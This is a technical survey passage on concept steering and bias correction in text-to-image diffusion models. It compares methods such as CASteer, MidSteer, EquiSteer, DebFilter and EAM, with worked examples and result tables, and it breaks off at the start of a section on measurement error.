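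A fixed amount works less well for removal, because "a furious man" contains more anger than "an angry man", and his face contains more of it than the wall behind him. CASteer therefore estimates how much of the concept is present at each position from the dot product $s\cdot h$, and subtracts in proportion:

$$h' = h - \beta\,(s\cdot h)\,s .$$

Suppose $h=(3,4)$ and $s=(1,0)$, so that $s\cdot h=3$. With $\beta=1$ the formula gives $(0,4)$, the same orthogonal projection that Chuang and colleagues applied to text embeddings, and the concept is gone. With $\beta=2$ it gives $(-3,4)$, which contains just as much of the concept's opposite. (The calculation needs $s$ to have length 1. The published formula divides by the squared length instead, which is probably a misprint.)

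The effect of reversing $s$ depends on the prompts that define it. If $s$ is the difference between "a girl with an apple" and "a girl with a pear", reversing it turns apples into pears. A direction for "angry" has no named alternative, but when Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from a portrait of a man, he looked happy. They use $\beta=2$ even for erasing a concept.

At $\beta=2$, steering becomes concept replacement. Steering can also be done by weight editing. The formula multiplies $h$ by the matrix $I-\beta ss^\top$, so multiplying the layer's output weights by this matrix once, before generating any images, has the same effect. This works only if $s$ is the same at every step and the method skips the rescaling, which depends on $h$.

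### How well CASteer removes concepts

Gaintseva and colleagues built a direction for nudity from 216 pairs of prompts. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity, often without a direct request for it. The table shows how often each set produced nudity.

| Prompt set | Unedited | UCE | MACE | CASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
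| P4D | 98.7% | 66.7% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 33.1% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 86.7% | 18.3% | 58.1% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 43.0% | 17.6% | 14.8% |

CASteer did better than UCE on every set and about as well as MACE on three, although MACE requires training. It failed on more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. On ordinary captions, its images stayed closer to the original model's than MACE's did (FID of 28.5 versus 52.2).

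In another test, removing Snoopy lowered the images' CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" from 78.5 to 49.0. Images of Mickey Mouse still matched his name nearly as well, with a score of 71.9 compared with 74.7 before, whereas ESD reduced that score to 58.0. But the FID between the old and new Mickey images was 69, so they had changed a good deal.

Steering a single attention layer was not enough, while steering every layer of SDXL could change the image's whole layout. Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering the second half of the U-Net was a good compromise.

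### From removal to a one-way switch

Reversal has the drawback of working in both directions. Let $(3,0)$ stand for a horse and $(0,3)$ for a motorcycle, with a unit direction that points from motorcycle to horse. Subtracting the component along this direction twice turns $(3,0)$ into $(0,3)$, as intended, but it also turns $(0,3)$ into $(3,0)$, so a user who asks for a motorcycle gets a horse.

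Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, address this with a theory of affine steering, in which every correction has the form $f(x)=Ax+b$. They start from LEACE, a theorem on concept erasure by Belrose and colleagues. Let $X$ be a layer's activation, and let the label $Z$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. If the average activation is the same with and without the concept, $X$ and $Z$ have zero covariance, and no linear predictor can detect the concept better than a constant guess. Among all affine maps that make the covariance of $f(X)$ and $Z$ zero, LEACE finds the one with the smallest average squared change, $E\|f(X)-X\|^2$.

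For a single concept the solution has a simple form. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two average activations, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed here to be invertible), then

$$f(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

When $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma=I$, this is CASteer's formula with $\beta=1$. Subtracting the component once is therefore the optimal erasure if the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. If the average were $(2,4)$ in the earlier example, LEACE would move $(3,4)$ only to $(2,4)$, while plain subtraction would move it past the average to $(0,4)$.

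Gaintseva and colleagues prove a similar result for $\beta=2$. Doubling the subtraction in LEACE gives the smallest change that reverses the sign of the covariance. They call this map LEACE-Switch. It assumes that every sample shows one concept or the other. This is false for horses and motorcycles, but the map still swaps them.

MidSteer drops both requirements. It uses separate labels, $Z_1$ for the source concept and $Z_2$ for the target, and requires

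$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Z_1)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_2).$$

Writing $a$ and $c$ for the covariances of $X$ with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the affine map that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change is

$$f(x)=x+\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}\,(c-a).$$

The proof assumes that the variances are finite, that $a$ and $c$ lie in directions along which the activations vary, and that $a$ is nonzero, meaning the source concept leaves a linear trace in the layer. If $c=0$, the formula reduces to LEACE.

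In the simple case with $\mu=0$, $\Sigma=I$, $a=(1,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$, MidSteer multiplies activations by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The horse $(3,0)$ becomes $(0,3)$, and the motorcycle $(0,3)$ does not change. TIME's worked example approaches the same matrix as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. TIME applies its matrix to text vectors and MidSteer applies its matrix to layer outputs, but they solve nearly the same problem. MidSteer's $\Sigma$ serves the same purpose as UCE's preserve list, because it heavily penalizes changes along common directions. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from 50,000 samples, so nobody has to choose what to protect.

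"Concept Replacement and Semantic Steering for Reducing Bias in Text-to-Image Generators" tests the switch from horses to motorcycles on SDXL. The table shows how closely the images matched "motorcycle" according to CLIP, and how much images of motorcycles and cows differed from the unedited model's.

| Method | Match, horse prompts | Match, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycles | FID, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
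| Unedited | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods replaced the horses, but only MidSteer left the motorcycles unchanged. The theory predicts this, so the result is good evidence that the linear description fits these layers fairly well.

The results for switching violence to peace are less clear. At strength 3, MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 12.5 and raised the peace score from 71.8 to 90.5, while plain steering reached 42.2 and 74.5. At strength 5, plain steering had the higher peace score (96.5 compared with 94.0), although the paper's text reports MidSteer's as the best. MidSteer also changed the pictures more at both strengths. Equal strengths are not directly comparable, because plain steering completes a switch at strength 2 and MidSteer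 at strength 1. The theorem also doesn't cover strengths 3 and 5, because its condition holds only at strength 1.

The theorem guarantees the smallest average change to one layer's activations, but nothing about the finished picture. Gaintseva and colleagues did not test MidSteer on demographic balance. Balancing demographics would also require a random choice for each image.

### EquiSteer: check, clear and add

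Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, add that choice to CASteer. Their gender directions come from 126 pairs of prompts such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", none of which mentions a profession. For each image, EquiSteer does the following:

1. **Check the prompt.** At the first denoising step, it takes the dot product of one layer's output with each gender direction and finds the highest value anywhere in the picture. If this exceeds a threshold, EquiSteer assumes that the prompt states a gender and generates the image normally.
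2. **Choose.** Otherwise it picks "male" or "female" at random with equal probability.
3. **Clear.** At every layer and step, it removes whatever lies along the gender directions.
4. **Add.** It adds the chosen direction, at the average strength found with prompts that state the gender, and rescales.

Gaintseva and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the average reading for neutral prompts and the average for prompts that state a gender. They used cleaners and counselors to set it, two professions that don't appear in the tests.

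Clearing before adding makes the result independent of the starting bias. Take $(3,4)$ again, with $(1,0)$ as the male direction and $(-1,0)$ as the female one. Adding 2 units of "female" gives $(1,4)$, which is still on the male side. Clearing first gives $(0,4)$, and adding the 2 units then gives $(-2,4)$, which is on the female side. The same steps would also override a user's request for a man, so EquiSteer needs the check.

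The next table shows what each part contributed in Stable Diffusion 1.5, across eight professions. (The paper's gender measure is half of Δ, so the figures here are doubled. The last two columns assume that most images were correct in every profession.)

| Version | Δ, neutral prompts | Correct when prompt says "female" | Correct when prompt says "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add only | 0.33 | 98% | 88% |
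| Clear and add | 0.19 | 89% | 73% |
| Check, clear and add | 0.10 | 99% | 99% |

The check preserved almost all requests for a particular gender. It also improved the balance for neutral prompts, which is odd because it can only switch the correction off.

With the full method, the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%, and the share of women among technicians from 0.7% to 37.5%. The average Δ fell from 0.81 to 0.10, compared with 0.33 for both Fair Diffusion and weak guidance in the study by Kim, Kim and colleagues. The EquiSteer paper's score of 0.80 for UCE looks like a faulty baseline. UCE barely corrected anything in this test, yet its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 18.1, from 26.4 for the unedited model. This is unlike UCE's results elsewhere.

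EquiSteer also worked on SDXL, where Δ for gender fell from 0.76 to 0.15. Δ was higher, at 0.35, on prompts for "a photo of a face" of someone in a profession, but this was still much better than FairImagen's 0.74 on the same prompts. Pooling all the professions would have hidden the imbalance within them, because men and women were almost equally common overall.

Other attributes were harder to balance. EquiSteer cut the average gap between observed and equal shares by more than three-quarters for five racial groups, but by only 31% to 41% for body type. After the age correction, 70% of the doctors SDXL generated still looked middle-aged, down from 95%.

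The check applies to the whole image, so a prompt for "a male doctor and a nurse" may leave the nurse uncorrected. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the check also sometimes misjudges prompts about one person.

### DebFilter: changing the value of one word

Steering the output of a cross-attention layer affects every position in the image. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) instead changes the value vector of a single word, which affects only the positions that attend to that word.

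They start with a neutral prompt, such as "a person who works as a CEO", and a version that specifies the less common gender. They then calculate which value for the subject's token would make the neutral prompt produce the other prompt's output. Let $M_{im}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to that token, and let $r_i$ be the target output minus the contributions of all other tokens. The best value in the least-squares sense is

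$$v=\frac{\sum_i M_{im}\,r_i}{\sum_i M_{im}^2}.$$

Positions that attend strongly to the word get the most weight. Lee and Kim repeat this in all 16 cross-attention layers and find the one token embedding that comes closest to producing all the calculated values. Subtracting the original embedding gives an offset, which they average over the first two denoising steps and over three professions (CEO, firefighter and driver). Adding the offset moves a word towards "female", and subtracting it moves the word towards "male".

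Because the offset is tied to a word, it can change two people in the same image in different ways. For the prompt "a doctor and a nurse", Lee and Kim made the doctor a woman and the nurse a man. They show this only in example images, and note that the method fails when Stable Diffusion itself applies a description to the wrong person.

For balancing, they applied the offset to about half the images of each profession in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This worked very well for many one-sided professions. Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.05 for mechanics, from 0.88 to 0.05 for engineers and from 0.95 to 0.05 for nurses. Δ fell much less for some others, including secretaries (1.00 to 0.87), receptionists (0.95 to 0.87) and janitors (0.97 to 0.87), and stayed at 0.95 for housekeepers.

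Professions that were already near balance got worse, with Δ rising from 0.03 to 0.50 for auditors and from 0.02 to 0.43 for solicitors. This happens because if half the people are already women and the method changes half of the men to women, 75% are women and Δ is 0.5. Lee and Kim also chose the direction for some professions based on social stereotypes, although the model sometimes leaned the other way. Measuring the model's skew first, and using it to set both the direction and the fraction, would avoid these failures.

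Some of the reported successes are doubtful. The main results report a Δ of 0.017 for dentists after correction, but the share of images reported as changed implies a Δ of about 0.33, and the appendix lists 0.367.

### Keeping the correction on the person

A correction that changes more than the person can introduce a new stereotype. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When UCE or the learned h-space vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues changed the man's apparent race, the house sometimes became shabbier too.

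Their method, entanglement-free attention (EFA), adds extra tokens to cross-attention, for example those of "a female person". A small trained network looks at the developing image and predicts how much attention each position should pay to them. If $P$ holds these predicted scores and $V_a$ the values of the extra tokens, the layer computes

$$O=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\left[\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt m},\,P\right]\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\V_a\end{bmatrix}.$$

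Where $P$ is very low, the layer behaves as before. Where it is high, the picture takes on the new attribute.

Park and colleagues train the network on 2,000 generated images per attribute, each with a mask that marks the person. Given a noisy picture of a woman and a prompt containing "female", the network learns to add no attention, since nothing needs to change. Given the same picture and a prompt containing "male", it learns to restore the woman inside the mask while adding as little attention as possible outside it. At generation time, EFA needs no masks and picks the attribute at random.

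Park and colleagues tested 36 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 160 images of each. They measured background damage with LPIPS, comparing the area outside the person with the same area in the unedited image.

| Method | Δ for gender | Background LPIPS | Δ, prompts with a setting | Background LPIPS, prompts with a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.71 | – | 0.71 | – |
| UCE | 0.34 | 0.137 | 0.49 | 0.220 |
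| Learned h-space vectors | 0.26 | 0.229 | 0.31 | 0.321 |
| Concept Algebra, naming each gender | 0.02 | 0.158 | 0.02 | 0.240 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.049 |

The fourth method, Park and colleagues' own variant of Concept Algebra, balanced gender slightly better than EFA. So EFA's advantage is that it preserves the background. On captions without people, EFA's images were also nearly the same as the unedited model's (an FID of 0.23, compared with 11.65 for UCE).

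The masks account for only part of this. Training without them raised background LPIPS to 0.056, still far below the other methods' scores, and lowered Δ to 0.04. Park and colleagues suggest that cross-attention already directs gender words mainly to the person.

EFA takes more work to prepare than a direction computed from pairs of prompts, and it must be trained for each set of attributes. A version covering gender, race and age together added 9.4% to the model's parameters and 0.29 seconds to the 3.69 seconds needed to generate an image. EFA worked less well when faces were indistinct, as they often are in crowds. The main test avoided this weakness by using only random starting points that gave a detectable face in the unedited model.

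### Where does the model settle an open choice?

All these methods act on cross-attention. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong place to steer a choice the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, so the choice must begin in the random noise. They suggest that self-attention combines hints from different parts of the picture, such as a hairstyle and a trace of lipstick, into one consistent person.

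To test this, they generated images from neutral prompts and saved the activations after every self-attention and cross-attention layer. An automatic classifier labelled the finished images. For each layer and step, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. Probes on self-attention were generally more accurate than those on cross-attention, especially near the middle of the U-Net.

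A probe can show that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the layer determines the gender in the image, so Zaleska and colleagues also used the probes for steering. Their method, Implicit Choice-Modification (ICM), adds the probe's direction to the activations of two to four layers from step 15 onwards, with the target group chosen at random for each batch. They compared steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and also tried fine-tuning each kind of layer. The table gives the fairness discrepancy (FD).

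| Attribute | Unedited | Steer cross-attention | Steer self-attention | Fine-tune cross-attention | Fine-tune self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

Self-attention was clearly the better target for steering, but for fine-tuning it was better only for gender. Fine-tuning self-attention left the age imbalance slightly worse than it was without any correction.

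Steering only well-chosen layers also changes the pictures less. In SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the pictures more, with a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.78 instead of 0.89.

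In the main comparison, DiffLens balanced gender and age better than ICM, and the learned h-space vectors balanced race better, although the paper describes ICM's debiasing as superior. ICM's FD was 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race, and it beat DiffLens only on race. ICM follows prompts slightly better than both methods.

Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model's internal processing differs between when it chooses an attribute, such as gender, itself and when the prompt specifies it. When "a photo of a person" produced a man, a probe could distinguish the activations from those for "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy. For women, the accuracy was 71%. This is weak evidence for a separate mechanism, because the different wording would leave some trace in the activations anyway. Steering directions learned from explicit prompts also balanced gender about as well as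 those learned from neutral prompts (0.087 and 0.089).

ICM's finding seems to conflict with EquiSteer, which steers cross-attention and came close to an even split in the same version of Stable Diffusion. A likely explanation is that the two methods derive their directions from different comparisons. The value vectors in cross-attention depend only on the prompt, so a probe trained on neutral prompts has only different mixtures of the same neutral words to learn from, and these may contain little about gender. EquiSteer compares the outputs for "a man" and "a woman", so its direction contains information that the neutral prompt lacks.

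On this account, the model's own choice becomes visible in self-attention, but cross-attention is still an effective place to steer the model. A change made in cross-attention also passes into later self-attention layers, which can then spread it across the figure.

The amount of steering also differs. EquiSteer changes every cross-attention layer from the first step, before a figure has formed, while ICM's comparison changed only a few layers, and only after step 15. Separating these explanations would require applying both kinds of direction to both kinds of layer, at matched strengths and over the same steps.

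## What else changes when a bias is corrected?

Several steering methods bring the share of women among generated doctors close to half. But bias deviation depends only on this share, so it would be near zero even if every male doctor were examining a patient while every female doctor smiled at the camera. A correction can also change things it wasn't meant to, such as a person's age or the room they stand in. Entanglement, the overlap of attributes in a model's representation, causes much of this.

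### Why moving one attribute moves another

A steering direction for gender also includes any other difference between the examples of women and men used to build it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for gender and the second for age, and a model's typical man is at $(-1,1)$ and its typical woman, who looks younger, is at $(1,0)$. The steering direction from man to woman is then $(2,-1)$, so adding it to the activation for an older man produces a woman who looks younger than he did.

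A developer who knows the age axis can project it out, which leaves the pure gender direction $(2,0)$. The edit may still change age, because the network fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. If it has learned that women in pictures are young, it can draw a young face as soon as the figure becomes a woman. Weight editing has the same problem, as TIME's spillover between professions and UCE's compounding attributes showed.

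In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to measure entanglement inside the model. They computed one attention map for a gender word and another for the profession, kept the strongest 30% of positions in each, and divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered. This overlap score would be about 0.18 for two unrelated maps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.363 across 20 professions. Fair Diffusion reduced the gap between the shares of men and women from 0.59 to 0.14, but the overlap score rose slightly, to 0.393.

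Overlap isn't obviously bad, though. A doctor's face belongs to the doctor and also has an apparent gender, so it makes sense for the attention for both words to fall on it. BiasMap also has a correction that pushes the latent towards less overlap. It lowered the score to 0.215 but left a gender gap of 0.48, and a later test by some of the same researchers found that it hardly changed how the model depicts men and women.

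### Men working, women posing

That later test is part of *Strike a POSE*, in which Chakraborty and colleagues studied what they call depiction bias. They asked for men and women in equal numbers, so the head count was balanced from the start, and looked at how the pictures differed. The audit works as follows:

1. Generate a man and a woman in the same job from the same random noise, so that only the gender word differs.
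2. Have a vision-language model describe each person's activity, gaze, expression, body, clothing, grooming and objects, as well as the framing, without mentioning gender or age.
3. Group the recurring phrases into a fixed list of between 533 and 599 concepts per generator, such as "looking at camera".
4. Ask the model whether each concept applies to each picture.
5. For each concept, subtract the men's rate from the women's, and then subtract the same gap in portraits that name no job.

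The last subtraction separates the job's effect from how the generator draws women in general. If 50% of female lawyers smile and 20% of male lawyers do, the gap is 30 points. If the gap in plain portraits is 20 points, the job accounts for the other 10.

The audit covered 20 occupations in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. All four models tended to show men working and women posing. They gave men the tools of the job, as well as watches and glasses that the prompt didn't call for. These differences in activity did not appear in plain portraits, so removing only a general "female" direction would probably leave them in place. The differences tended to be larger in occupations that employ few women.

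Age was the most consistent difference. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators, and in three of them it was wider for better-paid jobs. A method that balances executives by turning half of them into women would therefore probably make the executives look younger too.

The direction of these findings is more certain than their size. When a second model described 800 of the images, the main gaps were all in the same direction as before, but the gap in performing a task was 19 points instead of 6. No human checked the labels, and all the prompts followed a single template.

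### Sharing the early steps

The layout that carries much of this bias forms in the first 10% to 25% of the denoising steps. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore developed Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), which makes the early steps the same for both genders. For the first $K$ steps, it replaces the prediction for the prompt with an average:

$$\bar\epsilon=\tfrac12\,\epsilon(c_{\text{man}})+\tfrac12\,\epsilon(c_{\text{woman}}).$$

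After step $K$, the model follows the user's prompt. Averaging the predictions for men and women roughly amounts to multiplying their probability distributions and taking the square root, which favours layouts that are plausible for both genders. Suppose the model shows 80% of men and 40% of women at work, and the rest posing. The square roots of the products are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.4}\approx0.57$ for working and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6}\approx0.35$ for posing. Rescaled to sum to 1, they would give about 62% of both men and women at work.

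The real results followed this pattern. With EAM, images showed women doing the job 3 to 10 percentage points more often and men 2 to 6 points less often. In some pairs, both people ended up posing.

The table gives two measures of the difference in posture, activity, framing and objects. The stereotype score is signed, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. The remaining gap is the total size of the job-specific differences, regardless of direction, as a percentage of the unedited model's total.

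| Generator | Stereotype score, unedited | Stereotype score, EAM | Remaining gap, EAM | Remaining gap, Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 129% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 71% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 105% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 88% |

EAM's headline reduction of 79% to 97% comes from the signed score. By the stricter measure, it removed 58% to 72% of the gap, still much more than the other methods compared. The signed score can hide reversed stereotypes. In this test, Fair Diffusion steered each gender away from its stereotyped poses. Its signed score on Stable Diffusion 2.0 was 0.02, slightly better than EAM's, but it had swapped some of the roles. For example, a female janitor mopped while the man stood by.

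EAM showed the requested gender in at least 95% of images and took about 1.2 times as much computation. Averaging the two text embeddings, as in the halfway embeddings discussed earlier, preserved the requested gender in 84% of FLUX images, compared with 99% for EAM.

Differences that form later mostly remained. The gap in expression, clothing and grooming fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. EAM also made jewellery on women slightly more common and changed perceived skin tone in about half the pairs. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it raised the share of women whose gender the second model labelled unclear from 13% to 21%.

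### When a hat carries a gender

Most tests of debiasing use bare prompts such as "a photo of an assistant". In *How Bias Binds* (AAAI 2026), Li, Chang and Chen added objects and colours, as in "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Such additions can shift the gender balance substantially. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding a scarf to the prompt raised the gender imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase reduced it for secretaries.

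Their bias adherence score estimates how much of a prompt's gender association comes from the added words. Let $c_m$ be the vector for the profession, $c_i$ the vector for any of the selected words (including the profession) and $p_k$ the average vector for gender $k$. The score is

$$B_{m,k}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq m}e^{[\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)]/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{[\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)]/\tau}},\qquad B_m=\max_k\big|0.5-B_{m,k}\big|,$$

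where $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. A word counts for more if it is closely related to the profession or to the gender. $B_m$ is zero when the profession and the added words contribute equally.

Equal contribution is an odd target for a measure of bias, because a profession and a hat can contribute equally while both lean female. Suppose "assistant" has a similarity of 0.3 to "female" and 0.1 to "male", "pink" has 0.8 and 0.6, and the two words have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. The exponents are then $1+0.3$ and $0.5+0.8$ for "female", and $1+0.1$ and $0.5+0.6$ for "male". Each pair is equal, so the score is zero, although both words are closer to "female". The score is more useful as a starting value for the correction. Leaving it out raised the remaining imbalance from 0.04 to 0.16.

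The correction separates each added word from gender with the same orthogonal projection that Chuang and colleagues used, but it keeps the part it removes. At each denoising step, if the developing picture leans towards men or women, the correction mixes in some of the removed part for the other gender. It also adjusts the attention given to the altered words.

The table gives averages for prompts with added objects and colours. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of VQAScore and one minus the imbalance. FairQueue, an earlier method, starts with the neutral prompt and then switches to one with learned tokens for a group.

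| Method | Imbalance | VQAScore | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Learned h-space vectors | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| FairQueue | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Token decoupling | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Li, Chang and Chen report a gain of over 10%. The gain over FairQueue comes entirely from images that match the prompt better, since the two methods balanced gender equally well. The result for the h-space vectors provides little evidence about added objects, because the vectors' imbalance was just as high on bare prompts (0.62), unlike in their developers' own tests.

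Removing the "woman" component from either "an assistant" or "a pink hat" made the person look male, but removing it from both phrases at once produced a hat with nobody wearing it. The researchers' explanation is that "woman" also means "human", so removing "woman" also removes some of "human".

In a small example of how this happens, the first coordinate stands for "human" and the second for "female", with "woman" at $(1,1)$, "man" at $(1,-1)$ and "assistant" at $(1,0.2)$. Projecting "woman" out of "assistant" leaves $(0.4,-0.4)$, which has less than half the original "human" component and leans male. Projecting out the difference between "woman" and "man", $(0,2)$, leaves $(1,0)$, which keeps the full "human" component and is gender-neutral. This fits Sambandham and Schön's finding that the vectors for "male" and "female" share a component. Li, Chang and Chen recommend leaving the main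 subject alone and decoupling only the words around it.

### Two people in one picture

A generator can seem unbiased when it draws one person but produce stereotyped images when it draws two. Wan and Chang (2024) tested this in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* with prompts that pair a stereotypically male role with a stereotypically female one, such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". Pairing 20 roles of each kind, in both orders, gave 800 prompts. They also used a sample of another 1,152 prompts, which pair a powerful position with a junior one in the same occupation.

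Stable Diffusion often failed to draw two people, so the results cover only OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Three annotators labelled the apparent gender of each person in the images. The stereotype score is the percentage of people who fit the stereotype minus the percentage who contradict it, so 0 means no overall tendency either way.

| Roles | One person | Two people | Two people, with FairCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
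| Stereotypically male jobs | −30 | 50 | −1 |
| Stereotypically female jobs | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| All jobs | 10 | 47 | 2 |
| Powerful and junior positions | 5 | 19 | 5 |

Most of the change was in stereotypically male jobs. When people in these jobs were pictured alone, 35% were men, but when they were pictured next to someone in a stereotypically female job, 75% were. The single-person figures come from only three images per role, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

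Wan and Chang also report that more than 74% of the two-person images showed occupational gender bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the images were scored. If an image counts as biased when either person fits the stereotype, choosing genders at random would give 75%.

When the prompt included a sentence saying that people of any gender can hold either role, the score for powerful and junior positions went from 19 to −11, reversing the stereotype. FairCritic, the proposed remedy, shows a batch of images to a vision-language model, which checks them for bias and writes more specific instructions for the next batch. One round brought the average scores close to zero, but opposite skews in individual jobs can cancel out in a signed average.

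Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond DALL-E 3. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open generators, including SDXL and PixArt-Σ. All of them had trouble with prompts about social relations, and their errors with interracial couples followed real-world stereotypes.

Most steering methods apply one correction to the whole picture, so they can't make the people within it less alike. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) found that their earlier method, Embedding Arithmetic, made the people within a picture more alike than they were without steering.

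Their new method steers each person separately. Partway through generation, a small network uses the model's self-attention to outline each person, and the method assigns each one a gender and race at random. It then makes one extra prediction per person, with that person's demographic vector added to the text embedding. If $v$ is the ordinary prediction, $v_i$ the prediction for person $i$ and $M_i$ that person's mask, the model follows

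$$v+\lambda\sum_i M_i\odot(v_i-v),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. On FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, this produced varied groups within single images, kept the overall balance competitive with other methods and left image quality near the unsteered level. The price is computation, since a picture of five people needs six predictions at every steered step instead of one.

### Four kinds of side effect

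In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured how often correcting one attribute skews another. They used ITI-GEN, which learns extra prompt tokens from reference images, to correct eight attributes one at a time across 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attributes included gender, age, clothing and setting. Their results and those of *Strike a POSE* provide an example of each common side effect.

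| Side effect | Measured example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed background | When one gender's prompt drove the early steps and the other's the rest, the image inherited 57–81% of the first gender's layout | Average the two predictions in the early steps |
| Changed second attribute | 29.4% of corrections made another attribute less balanced | Estimate the spillover before choosing what to correct |
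| Ignored instruction | Switching to the requested gender after the early steps lost it in 18–24% of images | Average the two predictions in the early steps |
| Lower image quality | With ITI-GEN, 92.8% of images contained a visible person, compared with 99% for a method that only rewrites prompts | Rewrite the prompt instead of learning tokens |

A correction can change the setting as well as the layout. Li, Chang and Chen noticed that assistants in pink hats often appeared in green fields, probably because pink hats are rare in office photographs. They did not count how often this happened. Entanglement-free attention protects the background more directly by applying the correction only to the person.

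The 29.4% figure for second attributes includes every decline, however small. With about 48 images per prompt, some of these would occur by chance. But some declines were large. For example, making images of athletes more ethnically diverse made them less balanced by gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men.

To predict such effects, Shukla and colleagues generate equal numbers of images for each value of one attribute, such as "a male musician" and "a female musician", and pool them. They then compare the balance of a second attribute before and after:

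$$IS_{xy}=w_y-w_y^{(x)}.$$

Here $w_y$ is the distance of attribute $y$ from its target in the original images, and $w_y^{(x)}$ is the same distance after balancing attribute $x$. If the age imbalance among musicians rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when gender is balanced, the result is −0.2, meaning that the correction would make the age imbalance worse. These predictions correlated well (0.65) with the actual effects of applying ITI-GEN.

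The paper's method, InterMit, uses the predictions to choose the attribute whose correction should help most, given the user's priorities. It corrects that attribute, measures again and stops once the overall imbalance is low enough. In one case, correcting ethnicity also balanced age well enough that no second correction was needed. Across the 26 occupations, InterMit needed an average of 2.38 corrections instead of 3.15 and left an imbalance of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN.

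That comparison is somewhat unfair to ITI-GEN, which can normally handle at most three attributes per prompt. Shukla and colleagues removed the limit and corrected up to five at once. Exceeding the limit may explain some of the missing people and ITI-GEN's lower visual quality score (0.73, compared with 0.82 for InterMit).

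## Do the reported gains hold across measures and newer generators?

Research groups rarely measure bias in exactly the same way. To produce a fairness score, they choose the prompts, the number of images to generate for each, the classifier that labels the people in them, the target, and how to calculate the distance from it. Each of these choices can change the score even when the generator stays the same.

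The choice of measure alone can change how a result looks. If 75% of the people in the images are men, bias deviation (Δ) is 0.5, the fairness discrepancy (FD) is 0.35, and gender entropy, where 1 is ideal, is 0.81.

### Sampling error and classifier error

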